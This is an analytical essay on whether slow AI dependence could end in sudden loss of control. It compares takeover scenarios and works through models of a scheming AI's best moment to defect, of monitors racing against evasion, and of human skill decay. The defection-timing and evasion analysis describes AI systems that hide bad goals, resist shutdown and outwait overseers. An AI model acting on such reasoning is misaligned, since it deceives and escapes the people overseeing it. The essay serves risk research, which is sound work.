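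*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI will advance without interruption while humans lose power. The assumption is especially doubtful in the perfect storm scenario, because a world of trade blockades and failing power grids might struggle to make advanced chips.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes the opposite complaint, that Kulveit and colleagues may be too optimistic about the present because their argument starts from institutions that still respond to human needs. If societies are already bad at recognising and correcting their mistakes, they have less of that ability to lose before humans lose control. Another defence, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, describes thoughtful people who repeatedly avoid the central argument. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't strengthen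 the argument.

### Collapse without a build-up

At the other extreme, some stories describe AI becoming so capable so quickly that society has no time to become dependent on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI system called Sable that manipulates its own training and smuggles out copies of itself. It then releases a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to the physical world. Kasirzadeh attributes the speed of such "decisive" scenarios to a feedback loop in which acquiring resources makes the system better at acquiring more, and nothing counteracts this. Christiano also expects something closer to this if AI improves fast enough, with the failure happening inside a laboratory rather than across the world.

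These stories resemble the runaway lorry that flattens a parked car, so years of stability beforehand would make little difference. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which each model helps to build and align the next, falls in between. Its fourth model is badly misaligned and secretly makes sure that the fifth is even worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* finds this more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump. If AI turns out badly, though, it expects a "hot mess" of many causes, with no single event to blame, and considers this likelier than either scenario.

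### How the accounts compare

Bostrom's treacherous turn and the second part of Christiano's account come closest to describing a slow build-up followed by a fast collapse. Both depend on AI systems having hidden or changing motives. Accounts based only on ordinary faults or human dependence on AI are less specific about why the collapse would be fast.

| Account | Build-up | Calm | Trigger | Fast end? |
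|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh, perfect storm | Many AI-related harms that weaken society | Little, though people get used to each harm | Cyberattack on power grids | Yes, because failures spread between connected systems |
| Christiano, first part | Systems that pursue what is easy to measure | Yes, people get richer | None | No |
| Christiano, second part | Influence-seeking systems and reliance on automation | Yes, the systems do useful work | War, disaster or cyberattack | Yes, because many systems fail together |
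| Bostrom, treacherous turn | One system's strength | Yes, its record keeps improving | It becomes strong enough to win | Yes, because it no longer gains by cooperating |
| Stix and colleagues | AI systems' capabilities, access and permissions | Yes, while loss of control is "suspended" | Misalignment or a plain fault | Possibly |
| Barrett and colleagues | Weakening controls | Yes, and it makes people complacent | An event that exposes several weaknesses | Not specified |
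| Disempowerment spirals | Shrinking ability to respond | Sometimes | None needed after the threshold | Often faster towards the end |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people by AI | Yes, the economy grows | None | No |
| Sudden-jump stories such as Sable | Little or none | Not needed | A jump in capability | Yes, because the system's power feeds on itself |

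## Is a slow build-up followed by sudden loss of control a coherent story?

Anyone who thinks that a long calm could end in a sudden, permanent loss of control of AI is committed to five claims:

1. Something accumulates over the years, such as people's reliance on AI.
2. It causes little visible trouble while it grows.
3. Past some level, a small trigger is enough to start a collapse.
4. The failure then spreads faster than people can respond.
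5. People cannot undo the damage.

All five claims have to be true of the same systems, which is harder to show than finding a separate example of each. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, for instance, doesn't include the long period of stability. If each claim were 70% likely given the ones before it, all five together would be about 17% likely (0.7^5). Without the claim that the damage is permanent, the other four would be about 24% likely, but they would describe a bounded loss of control.

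Three stories might fit all five claims. People might come to depend on AI that still works as intended, they might stop checking AI they trust, or AI systems with unwanted goals might behave well until they see a good moment to defect.

### Dependence on AI that works

Suppose a hospital needs 20 pharmacists to check its prescriptions by hand. It buys an AI system that does the job equally well, and over ten years lets the staff shrink to five. The hospital now depends more on the AI system, but nobody has been harmed.

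Then the AI system goes down. The hospital can safely fall two days' work behind. With 15 pharmacists, the backlog grows by a quarter of a day's work each day and reaches the limit after eight days. With ten it takes four days, and with five it takes less than three. A five-day outage that would have been a nuisance in the early years is now dangerous. If a thousand hospitals use the same supplier, they all reach their limits in the same week and can't lend each other staff.

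This is sudden, but it is hardly a loss of control. The hospitals suffer because the AI has stopped, and nobody is struggling to restrain it. The damage can also be repaired, because although training pharmacists takes years, no AI system is trying to prevent it. Dependence alone therefore leads to a sudden shortage, much like the one in a country whose foreign lenders stop lending. For humans to lose control, something must also be wrong with the AI, so that people want to switch it off but find that doing so would do too much harm.

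### Trust that nobody checks

People can keep approving an AI system's decisions after they have stopped really checking them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that requiring a human to approve everything an AI system does removes most of the benefit of automation. Usually, they say, either the human ends up approving everything without checking it or a less careful competitor wins. A reviewer who works eight hours can spend two minutes on each of 240 decisions. If the AI system starts making 2,400 decisions a day, she has 12 seconds for each, but the records still show that a human approved every one.

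In this story, undetected flaws accumulate. To cause little visible trouble, they must be rare or appear only in unusual conditions, because people would notice frequent mistakes. Suppose AI systems write 10,000 pieces of hospital software a year, and one in a thousand has a flaw that matters only in an emergency. After ten years without an emergency, the software would have an excellent record even though it contained 100 serious flaws.

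Such flaws can spread quickly. Kasirzadeh points out that corrupted data can pass from one AI system to others through shared training, and that errors grow when systems build on each other's output. If a fault starts in one system and the number affected doubles every hour, it will be in 64 systems after six hours and more than 1,000 after ten. Whether the response comes in time depends partly on how the systems are designed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety limit.

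The trigger might be the discovery of a single flaw that makes people doubt everything they haven't checked, as in Gorton and Ordoñez's model of lending. But while lenders who lose trust ruin the borrower by withdrawing their money, people who lose trust in an AI system use their control over it to switch it off.

The discovery becomes a disaster only if people also depend on the system. They then know that they can't trust it and can't manage without it. This would be a real loss of control, although no AI system intended it. It would also be sudden, because the day before, people thought they had a choice. It would probably not be permanent, because people could test and repair the systems one by one, as long as they still had a trustworthy way to test them.

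### Systems that wait for their moment

AI systems that wait on purpose fit the five claims best. Their good behaviour would produce the calm, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, calls that turn "strategic betrayal" when the system deliberately pretends to be aligned. The collapse would be fast because the system would choose a plan that left people no time to respond, and permanent because it would keep working to prevent their recovery.

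This good fit depends on strong assumptions about the AI. The system must have goals that extend well into the future and understand its own situation. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), it must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because the system finds a way to prevent modification. The expectation need not be correct, so a system that wrongly believes its chance has come may also defect, and people would then see it fail.

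| | Dependence on working AI | Unchecked trust | Systems that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Lost skills and spare capacity | Undetected flaws | The systems' chance of winning |
| Why it looks calm | The AI does its job | Flaws are rare or dormant | Misbehaviour would give them away |
| Possible small trigger | An outage | Discovery of one shared flaw | A threat to replace them |
| Why it is fast | Many users share a supplier | Many systems share flaws and data | They choose a fast plan |
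| Can people undo it? | Yes, over years | Yes, if they can still test the systems | Perhaps not |

### How long would a system wait?

Waiting has a cost for the system too, because its developers may replace it or find it out. A simple model shows how this affects its timing. The model is only illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that if the system acts after t years, its chance of success is

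P = 1 − exp(−gt)

where g measures how fast its prospects improve. If g is 0.2, the chance is 18% after one year, 63% after five and 86% after ten. Meanwhile, developers replace or catch such systems at a yearly rate h, so the chance of lasting t years is exp(−ht).

By waiting a little longer, the system raises its chance of success at a rate of g(1 − P) a year. It also risks losing the chance it already has, which costs it hP a year. It does best to act when the two are equal, which is when

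P = g/(g + h)

With g at 0.2, this is what would happen to 1,000 such systems if each acted at its best moment:

| | Low risk (h = 0.1) | High risk (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to act | After about 5.5 years | After about 11 months |
| Chance of success at that time | 67% | 17% |
| Systems that developers replace or catch first | 423 | 598 |
| Systems that try and fail | 192 | 335 |
| Systems that try and succeed | 385 | 67 |

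Systems at high risk are impatient, and fail five times for every success. People would probably see several failed attempts, each a warning, before one succeeded. Patient systems succeed twice for every failure, so the first attempt would probably succeed. The chance that any one system eventually succeeds depends only on the ratio of h to g. For patient systems, doubling the rate at which developers catch or replace them, or halving the speed at which their prospects improve, would cut that chance from 38% to 25%.

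Frequent replacement is therefore a good defence in this model, but a sudden threat of replacement is dangerous. In the first months, such a threat would provoke a hopeless attempt. After three years, a patient system has a 45% chance of success and would otherwise wait until its chance reached 67%. If its developers then announce that they will soon replace it, raising h from 0.1 to 1, it should act as soon as its chance exceeds 17%. It passed that level two years ago, so it acts at once, with a 45% chance of success.

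AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story of this kind. In this variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company learns that its most capable model is misaligned, tries to shut it down, and meets resistance. In one ending of *AI 2027* itself, the shutdown goes ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the situation to a security dilemma between states. People fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and AI anticipates that people may shut it down, so each has a reason to move first.

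### What the timing model leaves out

The system in the model gains nothing if its developers replace it. To show why this matters, *How much overlap is there between the utility function of ...*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of an AI that expects a smarter one to replace it in about a year. The current AI may have to try to take control before then if its successor has different goals, but if their goals overlap, it can leave the attempt to the successor, which has better prospects.

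Let r be how good the system considers replacement, where 1 is as good as its own success and 0 is worthless. The system should then wait until its chance of success reaches

P = (g + rh)/(g + h)

With h at 1 and r at 0.5, the system waits until it has a 58% chance of success, which takes more than four years. Only about one system in 80 lasts that long. Nearly all of them would be replaced without acting, and people would see no warning, even though each system had lasted only about a year on average. How far successive models share unwanted goals could therefore matter more than how often developers replace them.

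The best time to attack also depends on how the chance of success grows. Suppose it starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%. A system with h at 0.1 now waits more than six years, until it is certain to win, while one with h at 1 attacks immediately with its 1% chance. But if the chance doubles every four months, even the system with h at 1 does best to wait until it is certain to win. That takes a little over two years, and about one system in nine survives that long. Faster progress in AI can therefore remove the warnings that frequent replacement would otherwise produce.

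The model also assumes that the system judges its chances correctly. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly assumes that an AI system which tries to take over has a realistic chance of success and is fairly good at judging it, but notes that this assumption can be relaxed. A patient system that believed its chances were improving four times as fast as they really were would act after less than three years, thinking its chance of success was 89% when it was 42%. A system that could get most of what it wanted by cooperating might never act.

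### Would every system wait?

If AI systems differ, the least patient ones will act first, and people may learn from their failures before the patient ones are ready. Variety therefore makes warnings more likely, but the warnings come from real attacks, which can succeed. If five unrelated systems each face a replacement rate of 1, there is a 92% chance that at least one lasts long enough to attack and a 29% chance that at least one attack succeeds.

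Some systems might also take people's side. *The polarity problem draft* compares a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned with a large population in which 10% are aligned. It suggests humanity is probably better off with the population, because some of its members will be on our side. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 88%. One aligned system wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because it would need enough strength to help, and people would have to work out which system to believe.

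Both arguments depend on the systems being independent. If developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, the models may have the same faults, and 20 of them may be little better than one. A company can also run thousands of copies of a single model. Christiano discusses why many systems might in effect coordinate and fail together in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Copies wouldn't need to communicate, because each would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But similarity also helps people, since a developer who catches one copy misbehaving learns about all of them.

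### Do small failures lead people to fix the problem?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a dangerous system would ever reach a position of power. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, for example, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They accept that a system might behave well only during testing, but consider deception "a mere engineering problem" because developers can look inside the system and better AI makes deception easier to detect.

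This argument holds up well for systems that are clumsy or too literal, but it is weaker for systems that wait, because screening removes only the ones that misbehave early. Suppose that 80 out of 100 systems are trustworthy, ten have bad goals and are impatient, and ten have bad goals and are patient. If people catch all the impatient ones, the share with bad goals falls from 20% to 11%. But all the remaining bad systems are patient, and a better record makes people more willing to trust the systems that remain. To remove the patient ones too, developers need to detect bad goals without waiting for bad behaviour.

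People also correct only the harms they can trace to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, it is fairly clear who is responsible. Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, researchers still disagree about them, and regulators have been slow to act. Unchecked trust in AI could produce either kind of harm. If an AI prescribes the wrong dose, investigators can examine the patient and the prescription, but a slight bias across a million loan decisions may have no obvious victim.

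Companies that are racing each other may not slow down even after a clear warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that, whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone worse off by D. Winning is then worth 100 − 0.1D and losing is worth −0.1D. The difference is 100 whatever D is, so a warning that raises everyone's estimate of D from 200 to 2,000 gives nobody a reason to slow down.

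The warning can even speed up the race. Suppose a company believes the risk of disaster would be 5% if it won and 10% if its rival did. Winning is then better than losing by 100 + 0.05D, where D is the harm the company would suffer in a disaster. The warning raises this difference from 110 to 200. In the model, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to change the rewards, for example by prompting governments to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

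This happened with Cruise, where losing its licence made carelessness expensive. Small failures are therefore most useful when they are easy to attribute and a regulator can act on them. People also have to recognise them, and Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials could miss early warnings or raise false alarms that make people more sceptical.

### AI systems are not lenders

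Lenders rush to pull out of a country because each is better off leaving before the money is gone. AI has no obvious equivalent, since nobody has lent humanity its control of AI, no contract sets a repayment date, and the first to leave doesn't get a larger share. Who plays the lenders' role also depends on the scenario. The party that might suddenly withdraw is the suppliers if people depend on working AI, the people themselves if they have trusted AI without checking, and the AI systems if they have been waiting for an opportunity.

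An AI system that is waiting to defect usually shouldn't go first, because it will probably fail if it acts alone. A depositor who reaches the bank early, by contrast, gets her savings back. The systems are less like lenders than like Kuran's hidden opponents of a regime, who protest only when enough others have joined them. Revolutions can also be sudden, so a slow build-up could still end in a sudden loss of control even if AI systems don't behave like lenders. But a bank run can start because people fear a run, whereas a system that fears defecting alone has a reason to keep obeying humans. The exception is a system that expects to lose its chance soon, because it faces replacement or a rival is catching up.

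A nervous lender can also ask for more interest before she stops lending altogether, and everyone can see the rate. Rates are an imperfect warning, since markets overlooked the danger in Greece, but an AI system with doubts has no comparable way to express them without revealing itself.

Finally, most lenders want the borrower to survive. A bankrupt country can negotiate because its lenders would rather recover half their money than none, and afterwards it still has its schools, courts, factories and tax offices. Mexico recovered quickly, and even Lebanon's government outlasted its default. People might have nothing to offer an AI system that had escaped their control, and the system might treat their recovery as a threat.

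This difference matters less when no AI system is hostile. After a failure caused by dependence or unchecked trust, people could retrain staff, restore old software and rebuild, as countries do after a default. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems whose actions people can reverse, which would make recovery easier. Dependence or trust alone could therefore cause a permanent loss of control only if the initial damage left too little to rebuild with, and the history of default offers no evidence for that.

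### Can the calm last for decades?

Lebanon's currency peg lasted more than 20 years, and a dollar of debt was much the same at the end as at the beginning. AI changes far more quickly. By some measures, its capabilities double within months, and doubling every six months for ten years would increase them about a millionfold. People might feel that they had relied on the same technology for a decade when they had relied on ten or 20 different ones. The system in use at the end would have little in common with the one that earned a good record at the start, so that record would be little evidence of how dangerous the later system was.

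Decades of calm are possible if AI capabilities stop growing or society adopts them slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption. In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because laws, organisations and habits take time to change. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

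If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, people will have more time to notice problems. But the habits that make organisations slow to adopt a new system also make them slow to replace an old one. An organisation that takes 20 years to adopt AI may then keep the same system for another 20, as air traffic controllers have done with theirs. Slow adoption therefore makes a sudden collapse less likely soon, but it makes a long build-up of dependence more plausible.

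Dependence could easily grow for decades. If pharmacists work for 40 years and hospitals stop training new ones, half of the original workforce will remain after 20 years, though some will be out of practice. Undetected flaws can also last as long as the software does. An AI system that is waiting for the best time to act is less likely to wait for decades. In the timing model with g at 0.2, waiting 20 years is best only if the yearly risk of replacement or discovery is below about 0.4%. The risk is far higher when a developer releases a new model every year. Decades of stability before such a system acted would require either a line of models that passed on the same unwanted goals or a system so deeply embedded that nobody replaced it.

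### Which versions survive?

Dependence on working AI and unchecked trust in it can together lead to a loss of control if many institutions rely on a few similar systems, nobody has kept a fallback, and the flaws stay dormant until an emergency. Neither is enough alone. This explanation doesn't require unusual assumptions about AI's motives, and the conditions could build up over years or decades. The loss of control would be sudden and perhaps terrible, but people could probably recover.

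AI systems that wait before acting could cause a permanent loss of control, but only if they have lasting unwanted goals, can hide those goals from people who inspect their internals, and can judge their chances of success well. Most of them must also be patient, unless an early attempt happens to succeed. If developers keep replacing models with unrelated successors, a few years of calm are more plausible than a few decades, and failed attempts would probably interrupt even a few years.

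Human dependence on such systems would make them more willing to wait. A hospital that can't manage without its AI system is unlikely to replace it every year, or to switch it off because of a suspicion. In the timing model, when the replacement rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the chance that a system eventually succeeds rises from 7% to 38%, and the number of failures people see falls from five for every success to one for every two successes.

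## Do quantitative models of AI oversight predict collapse or smooth decline?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to test and monitor other AI systems. This helps people keep up with the other systems if most of the monitors are trustworthy, but people lose that help if too many are not. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of this process, using numbers estimated mostly from public data. Under its central estimates, human control weakens gradually, and no single event decides the outcome.

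### A race between detection and evasion

The model divides the labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into human labour, cooperative AI labour and uncooperative AI labour. AI labour is uncooperative if someone auditing it thoroughly later would object to it and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way. EleutherAI counts labour by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both the cooperative and uncooperative categories.

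New uncooperative labour has two sources. Well-meaning humans and AI systems produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative AI also reproduces itself. Developers intercept the kinds of misbehaviour that they have already found and fixed. With the central estimates, the amount that gets past them is

N = (1 − f) × [k(c + h) + u]

Here c and u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1, and h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The leakage rate k is 0.062, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that fixes now stop, about 28%. If T is all new labour, the uncooperative share moves towards N/T:

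change in u = γ(N/T − u)

The number γ, which is 1.75, measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. One unit of time in the model is how long AI labour takes to grow 2.7-fold, which is about seven months if it doubles every five months, as EleutherAI assumes.

At the start, there are 500 units of human labour for every 100 of AI labour, and five of those 100 are uncooperative. The other 595 units let through 37 more uncooperative units, and the original five reproduce themselves, bringing the number to 42. Fixes stop 28% of these, leaving 30 out of a total of 592, so the uncooperative share stays at about 5%.

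Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour no longer matters. Of 100 units of AI labour, 95 are cooperative but leak about six uncooperative units, and the other five reproduce themselves. Fixes leave eight of these 11 uncooperative units, out of a total of 98. About 8% of new labour is therefore uncooperative, up from 5%. The share rises because human labour no longer dilutes the uncooperative AI's ability to reproduce itself, even though nobody has become more careless.

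The fraction that developers can fix depends on how much they notice. EleutherAI treats this as a contest between m, the stock of problems that monitoring has uncovered, and e, the stock of ways in which misbehaviour can escape notice. The observed fraction of misbehaviour is

o = m/(m + e)

and the two stocks change roughly as follows:

change in m = a(c + h)/T − m

change in e = a(1 + 2u/T) − e

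The parameter a is how fast monitoring advances relative to AI as a whole. Humans and cooperative AI add to monitoring, m. Evasion, e, grows partly because larger and stranger systems are harder to monitor, even if none of them is hiding anything, and partly because uncooperative AI works to increase it. The 2 means that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. EleutherAI chose this number mainly because a failed deception could be fatal to the AI system, while a missed detection harms the monitor much less. The terms −m and −e reflect that both stocks shrink relative to a growing amount of AI labour.

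Developers need time to fix what they find. In the long run, they have fixed about 56% of the problems they know about, so they can stop 28% of all misbehaviour if they notice half of it.

### Where the central estimates lead

On the central estimates, AI labour equals human labour after about a year, and nothing changes abruptly at that point. The uncooperative share, which starts at 5%, passes 10% about 1.4 years later. EleutherAI treats 10% as the threshold of high risk, though this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The share doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after AI labour equals human labour, and it settles at about 25%. By then, monitors notice only about a third of misbehaviour, but the resulting fixes are just enough to stop the share from growing.

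EleutherAI also ran the model many times, varying seven uncertain quantities. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of these runs. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run passed that level about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour. The fastest quarter took less than five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years. EleutherAI concludes that failure is "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow."

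These results are very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured well. Halving the leakage rate, tripling monitoring effort, or making fixes six times faster would each be enough to keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Speeding up fixes beyond that would help very little, because developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed.

The most doubtful assumption is that all the misbehaviour developers observe today reproduces itself. Hardly any of it does, but EleutherAI expects this to change and builds the change into the model from the start. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The central run is therefore better evidence of how the factors in the model interact than of what will happen.

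### Do good and bad futures look alike?

It is hard to tell early which kind of path we are on, because people see only the misbehaviour that monitors notice. EleutherAI found that for every good path in its sample, there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. For example, the observed rate is 3.6% whether 6% of AI labour is uncooperative and monitors notice 60% of it, or 12% is uncooperative and they notice 30%. EleutherAI thinks monitors now notice between 30% and 90% of misbehaviour, so its estimate of today's observed rate, 2.5%, would fit an uncooperative share anywhere from 3% to 8%.

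The finding is weaker than it sounds, though. Two percentage points is a wide margin when the rate starts at 2.5%. Paths with observed rates of 1% and 3% would count as look-alikes, but auditors who examined 1,000 tasks would expect ten cases on one and 30 on the other. The 10% threshold also makes some look-alikes inevitable, because a path that ends at 9% counts as good and one that ends at 11% counts as bad. It would be more worrying if paths with very different endings looked the same.

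The equations partly allow this. With the central estimates and negligible human labour, an observed rate of about 3% fits a true share of either 7% or 90%, because at 90% so little cooperative AI is left to notice anything. But to get from 7% to 90%, the true share has to pass through the middle of the range, where the observed rate climbs to about 10%. Someone could confuse the two situations from a single reading, but records kept over time would show the peak.

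EleutherAI constructed a takeover scenario with no obvious peak, but it had to assume that monitors notice only about 7% of misbehaviour today and that nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative. These assumptions are possible in principle, but far outside its own estimates.

Observation is still useful despite the look-alikes. Among the sampled runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those where it was higher. A good record should therefore make people more optimistic, but a 40% chance of a bad outcome is far too high for them to relax.

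### Why the decline is smooth

EleutherAI acknowledges that the smoothness is partly built into the model. Leakage, the fix rate and uncooperative AI's ability to reproduce itself stay constant throughout a run, so nothing can abruptly get worse. When it imitated the *AI 2027* scenario by raising leakage to 0.9, the uncooperative share rose from about 25% to nearly 100% while AI labour grew tenfold, which would take about 17 months at the assumed growth rate. Observed misbehaviour rose sharply first, because the new uncooperative systems needed time to develop ways of hiding.

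Smaller fluctuations matter too, because good periods don't cancel out bad ones if the bad ones can cause lasting damage. For example, a newly discovered way for bad behaviour to spread might work for a few months until developers block it. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary over time, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and type of the variation.

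The model is also least reliable where a collapse would occur. EleutherAI warns that the model describes a world where cooperative AI is a large majority. If uncooperative AI became nearly as strong, it might attack or take over cooperative systems instead of just hiding from them, and developers might not have enough cooperative labour to suppress it. Both would speed up the decline. But people who saw widespread misbehaviour might stop expanding AI and spend the money on safety. The model leaves out all three possibilities, so its smooth curve up to 25% is little evidence of what would happen after that.

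### Borrowing skill from AI

Another model, from *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), is more explicitly connected with debt. It treats reliance on AI as a kind of borrowing and applies Minsky's idea that calm encourages risk. In the model, people have a stock of cognitive capital, which is what they can do without AI, and a stock of cognitive debt, which is the work they have produced with AI but could not reproduce or check themselves.

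Capital decays, and people rebuild it by working unaided. Debt grows whenever they hand over their thinking to AI, and it compounds because gaps in understanding make further learning harder. Deliberate practice adds to capital and reduces debt. In Meng's simulation, capital decays by 4% per period and debt compounds at 10%. Without learning or practice, the ratio of debt to capital, which Meng calls leverage, would rise by almost 15% per period (1.10/0.96) even if people took on no new debt.

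The debt does no visible harm until there is a crisis, such as an AI outage or a problem that AI can't handle. People estimate the risk of a crisis from how often they have seen one, so they lower their estimate by a fixed proportion after each quiet period. If they start at 30% and lower it by a twentieth each time, their estimate is 11% after 20 quiet periods. As their estimate falls, they use more AI, which raises leverage and the true risk.

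Losses grow faster than leverage because a crisis becomes both more likely and more harmful. The following illustration uses the form of Meng's equations with invented numbers. The chance of a crisis is 1 − exp(−0.1 × leverage²), and its severity is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The loss is severity times debt, minus the 1 unit that people can absorb with their own skills:

| Leverage | Chance of a crisis | Average loss in a crisis | Expected loss |
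|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 33% | 3 | 0.99 |

When leverage doubles from 1 to 2, the expected loss grows about tenfold. Meng proves that expected losses accelerate like this near a threshold, given the assumed equations for risk and loss.

The gap between perceived and true risk depends much more on assumptions. Meng's introduction attributes the gap to rational Bayesian updating, in which people correctly revise their beliefs in light of evidence. But the model uses a cruder rule, under which quiet periods always make people less worried. Meng says that people who understood how debt affects risk might not become less worried. The model also assumes that true risk rises with leverage.

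In the model, people's incentives do lead them to use more AI when they feel safer, provided that a decline in the quality of AI doesn't cancel out the effect. The proof that leverage keeps rising is less convincing, because it assumes that debt compounds quickly and leaves out deliberate practice, the only thing in the model that reduces debt. The theory's calculation of the future cost of debt also requires the discount factor times one plus the compounding rate to be below 1, but in Meng's simulation this product is 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045. The simulated curves therefore illustrate the idea but don't confirm the theory.

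Meng's model can produce a sudden crisis after a long calm, but the underlying danger grows steadily. It resembles Cole and Kehoe's crisis zone, except that the yearly chance of a crisis rises instead of staying constant. People won't necessarily rely less on AI after a crisis. If they have to keep up their output and have lost some of their skills, they may patch the failure with more AI, and the next crisis will be at least as severe.

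### How a steady change can cause a jump

A small change can also have a large effect without any random crisis. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives a simple equation for this. Let z be people's capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and let s be how much exploratory work they still do themselves, also from 0 to 1. With the numbers Battu uses as an illustration,

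change in z = 4s × z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity that people gain through practice, and the second is what they lose through disuse. Because of the square, practice is worth much less when capacity is already low. A beginner learns more from an hour's work if there are still experts to explain what went wrong. To see what difference this makes, we can compare the results with those of the same equation without the square:

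| Exploratory work people still do (s) | Capacity settles at | It recovers only from above | Without the square, it settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 5% | 96% |
| 70% | 88% | 12% | 89% |
| 60% | 79% | 21% | 83% |
| 51% | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| 49% | 0% | No level | 74% |

As long as s is above 50%, capacity has two stable states, a high one and zero. As people do less exploratory work, the high state falls slowly and the level needed for recovery rises toward it. When s drops below 50%, the high state disappears and capacity falls to zero. Without the square, the same small change would reduce capacity by only two percentage points.

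Recovering lost capacity takes more human work than maintaining it. If capacity has fallen to 15%, people have to do more than 66% of the exploratory work before it starts to recover, although just over 50% used to be enough to keep it high. Using less AI may therefore not restore lost skills without retraining.

The level at which capacity eventually settles jumps, but capacity can take years to reach it. Suppose people who did no exploratory work would lose 63% of their capacity in a year. If s settles at 49%, capacity takes about 26 years to fall from 60% to 10%, because just below the threshold practice almost keeps pace with decay. If s settles at 40%, the same fall takes about six years. So a tipping point alone is not enough to make capacity collapse within days or weeks.

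Slower recovery from small setbacks may also give some warning. Capacity recovers most of the loss within about four months when s is 85%, but takes about four years when s is 51%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), whose model has a similar tipping point, also finds that the speed of recovery changes as the system approaches the threshold.

Nobody has shown that human skills have such a threshold. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulates people who delegate more to AI as it improves. When AI's ability rose from 85% to 90% of the maximum, average human skill fell from 0.59 to 0.16. Park, Kim and Han estimated the rate of forgetting from studies of students, doctors, GPS users and pilots, but say these studies don't support the threshold itself. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached the danger zone in 2023, so long-term studies of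 people's unaided skills could test the prediction now.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related model in which people stop contributing to shared knowledge because AI answers their immediate questions. In that model, collapse occurs only if people sharply reduce their own effort.

### What would make oversight collapse?

EleutherAI's model contains a loop that can produce two stable states. More uncooperative AI leads to more evasion and fewer fixes, which further increases the amount of uncooperative AI. With the central estimates and negligible human labour, the uncooperative share can settle at either 25% or 100%. As leakage rises, the lower level climbs to about 55%, then disappears when leakage reaches roughly 0.08. The central estimate of 0.062 is not far below that, and the range for human leakage extends to 0.083. *When AI builds AI, will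 we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language summary of the model, says that small changes can tip the central path into a full takeover.

Even then the takeover would be slow, because the loop is weak. If leakage doubled to 0.124, the uncooperative share would take about three years to grow from 25% to 50% and another 11 years to reach 90%.

A faster collapse would require a stronger feedback loop. For example, uncooperative AI might corrupt the data and tools that cooperative systems use, so that leakage rises with the uncooperative share. If leakage rose by only 0.4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in that share, the share would no longer settle at 25%. If leakage rose by ten points instead, the share would go from 25% to 50% in about five months.

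The people who check AI could also be part of a feedback loop. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that automating junior work removes the experience that produces experts, while the experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. It calls human oversight unstable for these reasons, but adds that they don't necessarily lead to collapse. Adding this loop to EleutherAI's model would make monitoring less productive as AI takes over more of the work. The fix rate could also fall if developers found more problems than they could handle. The present version treats both monitoring productivity and the fix rate as constants.

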